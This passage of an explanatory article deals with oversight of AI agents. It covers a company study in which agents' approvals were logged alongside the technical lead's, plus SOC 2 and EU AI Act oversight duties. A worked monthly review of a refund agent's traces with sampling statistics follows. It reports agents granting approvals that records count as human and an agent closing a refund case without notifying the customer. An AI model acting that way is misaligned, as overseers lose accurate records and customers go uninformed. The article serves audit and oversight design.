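- **What they looked at.** The supervisor may have examined the photograph of the broken lamp or only read the agent's summary of it.
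- **Any conditions.** Until somebody has met them, the payment system treats the answer as a no.

Manji recommends giving AI agents their own accounts, counting only people's approvals, and letting only people change the approval rule. Bashi AI had not yet done this three days after the study ended, so the advice is untested there. These measures would also not stop people from approving things inattentively. Most of the 1,053 testers personally approved a dangerous command, and even a perfect record would have listed those as human approvals.

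### What standards and the law require

Bashi AI examined its approvals because it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which companies use to show clients that they protect data. SOC 2 is a professional standard, not a law. Under its criterion for changes, CC8.1, a company should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. The criterion doesn't require a second person's approval, but Bashi AI had chosen to offer such approvals as evidence. Manji expects an auditor would mistake the agents' approvals for the technical lead's own, and argues that the company should disclose them. No auditor has yet ruled on this.

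The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system works, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so that date may no longer hold. An ordinary refund desk would probably not count as high-risk, though it could sensibly adopt the same measures.

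### An owner, a reviewer and a monthly sample

One named person, such as the head of customer service, should own the refund procedure. The owner decides what the text requires, records the reason for each rule and has the authority to change it. Somebody else should review the traces, and that person shouldn't report to the owner or to the team that runs the AI agent. In a small shop, the reviewer could be an accountant.

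Code can check every trace for missing steps, so the reviewer should concentrate on what code can't judge, such as whether the agent really applied the policy after opening it. Suppose the agent skips this step in 5% of refunds. The chance that a randomly chosen refund includes the step is 0.95, and the chance that 60 of them all do is:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

The sample therefore contains at least one skipped step with a probability of 1 − 0.046, or about 95%. Rarer problems need much larger samples:

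| Share of refunds with the problem | Chance that 60 refunds include at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95.4% | 59 |
| 2% | 70.2% | 149 |
| 1% | 45.3% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every problem. If the reviewer overlooks half of them, the chance of finding at least one when 5% of traces have a problem drops from 95% to 78%. The shop can measure the reviewer's miss rate by adding a few traces with known faults to the sample.

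A sample of 60 refunds can reveal a problem but gives only a rough estimate of how common it is. If three of the 60 have the problem, the true rate could be from about 1% to 14%, so a rise from three cases in May to six in June may be due to chance. Combining three months gives 180 refunds, and nine problems among them would put the rate between about 2% and 9%. Slower drift will show up only over longer periods.

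A monthly review could then work like this:

1. Code checks all traces for missing steps and steps in the wrong order.
2. The reviewer reads 60 random traces and another 20 chosen for their risk, such as large payments. The 20 don't count towards the estimated rate, because they aren't typical.
3. A second person rereads 12 of the 60 without knowing the reviewer's verdicts.
4. The reviewer and the owner find out why each departure happened, using earlier traces and the history of the text.
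5. The owner changes the text or has somebody correct the practice, and records the reason and the date.
6. The team reruns the affected cases, and the next month's review looks at new cases of the same kind.

Except for the 60, the sample sizes in the second and third steps are starting points. The recheck of one trace in five follows the Gujarat experiment. An automated audit of the documents can run alongside the review, but it will miss some outdated rules.

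Suppose the reviewer finds four refunds without a written notification. In three, the customer heard about the refund on the phone, so the owner changes the procedure to allow this if the agent notes the call. In the fourth, the agent closed the case without telling the customer, so the team corrects the agent's practice rather than the procedure. If the same omission turns up again the following month, the shop should stop relying on the instruction and have the software block agents from closing a case without a message or a note of the call.
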